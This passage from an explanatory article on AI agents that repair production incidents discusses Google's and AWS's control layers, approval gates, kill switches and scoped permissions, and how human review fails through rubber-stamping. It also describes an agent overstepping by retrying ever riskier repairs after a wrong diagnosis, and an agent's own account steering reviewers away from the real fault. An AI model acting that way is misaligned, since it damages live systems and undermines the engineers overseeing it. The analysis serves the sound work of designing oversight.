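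The hard part of using the rule is estimating p, the chance that this action is right in this incident. That includes the chance that the agent has picked the right system to change, so p can't be taken from a benchmark score. The time saved, G, also varies. At 3 a.m. an engineer may need an extra half hour to get started, which would raise G to 60 minutes and lower the rollback's threshold to 50%.

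Rollbacks are not always easy to reverse either. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when AI-written changes arrive in quick succession, returning to an older version may also remove bug fixes and security patches released since then. They recommend switches that turn off a single feature without touching the rest. An agent must also choose between safer and riskier fixes when its diagnosis is right. For example, adding space to the full disk destroys nothing, while deleting old files to free space might.

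### How Google separates the decision from the action

Google's AI Operator chooses a repair but doesn't carry it out directly. Its request goes to a separate control system called Actus, which handles it in four steps:

1. Actus offers the agent a list of approved tools and turns its request into an exact plan.
2. It does a trial run, and checks that the action belongs to an open incident and doesn't clash with another action.
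3. It assesses the risk under current conditions. Moving traffic away from a group of machines may be safe at night but dangerous when the region is busiest. If the risk is too high for the agent to act alone, Actus asks an engineer to approve the action.
4. It carries out the action and monitors whether it worked.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses all the agents' actions, blocks new ones or withdraws permission to act alone across the whole company. Each agent has its own identity, separate from those of its developers, and gets permissions only when it needs them. Rate limits stop an agent that is stuck in a loop.

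An agent starts by proposing repairs for approval. It may act alone on a specific kind of incident only after a sustained, statistically significant record of success. A "rollback" proposal counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version.

That record depends partly on what engineers confirm when an incident ends. Software suggests which repair they applied, and they accept, correct or reject the suggestion. This saves work, but if engineers accept suggestions out of habit, the software's guesses would become the standard for judging the agent. The record could also credit a repair that only seemed to work. In the checkout incident, if the engineer rolled back the release and closed the incident during the few healthy minutes, the record would list the rollback as correct.

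AI Operator could make the same mistake. After a repair, it waits for a set period and finishes if the alert has cleared. If that period were two minutes, it would finish the checkout incident while the disk was still full.

The paper's figures for faster recovery come from tools that help people. Suggested causes gave the 10% reduction, and the average time to contain an incident fell by roughly 44% for incidents covered by a dashboard that gathers the relevant evidence. For AI Operator, Papapanagiotou and colleagues report thousands of runs and illustrate one correct diagnosis and one wrong one, but give no success rate, effect on recovery time or count of harmful actions. The design is detailed and sensible, but the paper doesn't show how much harm it prevents.

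### How AWS widened its agent's permissions

In August 2026 AWS let its agent make changes for the first time. According to AWS's *What's new* page, customers have to switch this on, and a log ties every approval and action to the operator who approved it. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026), published three days after the release, describes how the permissions work in practice.

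The standard role allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials, but AWS treats it as an upper limit. When an operator approves an operation, the agent receives temporary credentials for only that operation and the resources involved, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. Even with approval, the agent won't delete resources or alter the boundaries on its own permissions, so an operator who wants something deleted has to do it personally.

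Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. First, he removed the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and proposed adding a rule, but it couldn't do so because that operation wasn't on AWS's list of allowed operations. In the second test, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered.

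In the first test, these limits stopped a repair that appears to have been correct. A short list of permitted operations prevents many errors, but it also blocks correct repairs that would have saved minutes.

AWS has since added more control over multi-step repairs. Its plans already included ways to check that a repair worked and to reverse it. AWS's *Document history* lists guidance added on 2 December on running a plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back its changes.

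Customers can also have the fix delivered as a code change. In a design published by AWS, the DevOps Agent finds the cause and passes its plan to Kiro, which edits the code or configuration. Kiro's instructions limit it to three files and forbid it from adding or deleting files. They also tell it not to edit protected files, including the pipeline that runs it, and to change nothing if the plan is unclear. Software then checks the syntax, the number of files changed and whether any are protected, before a developer decides whether to accept the edit. These checks limit the size of a bad fix, but a well-written fix for the wrong fault would pass all of them.

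The same article reports that customers and partners who tried the DevOps Agent before its full release saw repairs up to 75% faster and root causes identified with 94% accuracy. It doesn't explain how they measured either figure, and both describe the agent's investigations, not the new controls on its actions. Even if the 94% is right, it would be high enough to justify automatic rollbacks in the worked example, but not automatic database restarts.

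AWS's newest safeguard is Greenlight, a service it released as a preview on 1 December (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). A company writes rules for its agents, and Greenlight uses formal logic to prove that the agents can't break them. AWS presents this as a way to avoid constant human approval.

A proof could be very useful for a rule such as "never delete a production database", but it is much less useful for "undo a release only if it caused the incident", because someone still has to establish the cause. An agent that undoes the harmless checkout release could comply with every rule the company had written.

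### When human approval fails

Both companies rely on a person to approve riskier changes. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction* page, the agent's run pauses until a person approves or rejects the change. The log shows who approved the change, but not whether that person checked the diagnosis.

Checking is difficult if the reviewer sees only the agent's own account. In the Kiro design, the description of the proposed change is the DevOps Agent's reasoning. That description might give accurate times for the release and the slowdown in the checkout incident, but nothing on the page would prompt the reviewer to check the disk.

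A reviewer therefore needs some evidence chosen by something other than the agent. Ordinary software could list every component that raised an alert, with the time of its first abnormal reading, and mark those the agent never queried. In the checkout incident, the database's disk would be at the top of that list, marked as never queried. AWS's agent already keeps a journal of its steps that it can't alter, which could show which components it queried. Google applies a similar principle to software development by requiring strict separation between the agent that writes code and the agent that writes the tests or reviews the result.

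People also approve actions out of habit. In the conference slides *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko concludes that this kind of human oversight doesn't work because people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions", but the slides include no measurements of approvals. Anthropic's experiment with coding agents is better evidence, since most testers approved a dangerous command. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the same approval fatigue among people who review AI-written code line by line, and would rather have them review designs and policies.

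The decision rule shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed repairs are right, and the reviewer approves all 80.

| Share of wrong repairs the reviewer stops | Wrong repairs that go ahead | Share of approved repairs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 80% |
| 14%, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment | 17 | 82% |
| 90% | 2 | 97.6% |
| 96% | 0.8 | 99% |

For the rollback, 80% is above the two-thirds threshold, so the agent could act without approval and still save time on average. For the database restart, even a reviewer who stops 90% of the wrong repairs isn't good enough. Approval alone is a weak defence against the most damaging actions, so it makes sense that AWS refuses to delete resources even with approval. Letting agents act without approval when a repair is reversible and would do little harm if wrong would also reduce the number of requests, which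 might help people pay attention to the rest.

### Agents as first responders

Some engineers want agents to answer every alarm first. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that on-call work is organised around the scarcity of human attention, so teams set their alarms to ignore weak signals, such as a 3% increase in the time taken by the slowest requests. An agent's attention is much less scarce, so it could examine all of these signals. It would close false alarms with an explanation, investigate the rest and fix what it could, either automatically or through a code change with the evidence attached. It would page an engineer only for a problem it could not solve. Tane is building a company that sells this kind of product.

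Anthropic's testing team already uses Claude as its first responder for failures in its automated tests, where a mistake is less likely to reach customers. Tane also suggests that teams start cautiously by giving an agent read access, pointing it at the alarm engineers most often dismiss, and having it post its conclusion before anyone looks. After two weeks, the team would then count how often its engineers reached a conclusion that the agent had not.

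This trial would be cheap and safe, but it would probably make the agent look more accurate than it is. Engineers who read the agent's conclusion first may adopt it. Alarms that everyone dismisses are also mostly false, so an agent that always answered "nothing is wrong" would nearly always agree with the engineers. The team would learn more if engineers wrote down their own conclusions before reading the agent's and if the trial included saved telemetry from real outages.

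Making it easier for an agent to investigate signals doesn't make its wrong actions less harmful. If an agent examined 1,000 weak signals a day and made an unnecessary change in response to 1% of them, it would make ten such changes to the live system every day. Investigating more signals is therefore much easier to justify than acting on more of them.

Lorin Hochstein answered Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He treats operations as a control problem, in which someone or something keeps acting to hold a system in a healthy state. A controller that has to handle more situations needs to be more complex. Agents have the necessary complexity, but it also makes their behaviour harder for people to predict. Hochstein compares this with aircraft accidents in which complex automatic controls behaved unexpectedly, including the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

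Hochstein expects that some teams will follow Tane's advice and that the agents will often succeed, but he worries about the incidents they can't handle. Tane assumes that an agent will then page a person, while Hochstein thinks it may instead attempt a repair, make the problem worse and try again. When engineers finally joined, they would have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and the agent itself, which might still be making changes that interfere with their work.

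In the checkout incident, an agent might undo the release, see the requests hang again and then restart the database. The engineer would find an older version of checkout, a disk still full and no record of the orders waiting in memory before the restart.

This is a forecast, and Hochstein doesn't cite an outage that happened this way, but parts of it fit the evidence. On SREGym's test clusters, one agent made about twice as many repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis as after a correct one. Tane's plan also depends on agents recognising when they can't solve a problem, but the models in CloudIR-Bench rarely declined to name a cause.

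Google's design addresses part of Hochstein's objection. When AI Operator can't find the cause of an incident, it passes the incident and a record of its investigation to a person, and the Red Button lets engineers stop agents that keep acting. But stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. A limit on attempts would help earlier. If an agent could make one reversible repair and then had to page an engineer, it would still handle the routine incidents Tane has in mind, and in the checkout incident it would have to stop before restarting the database.
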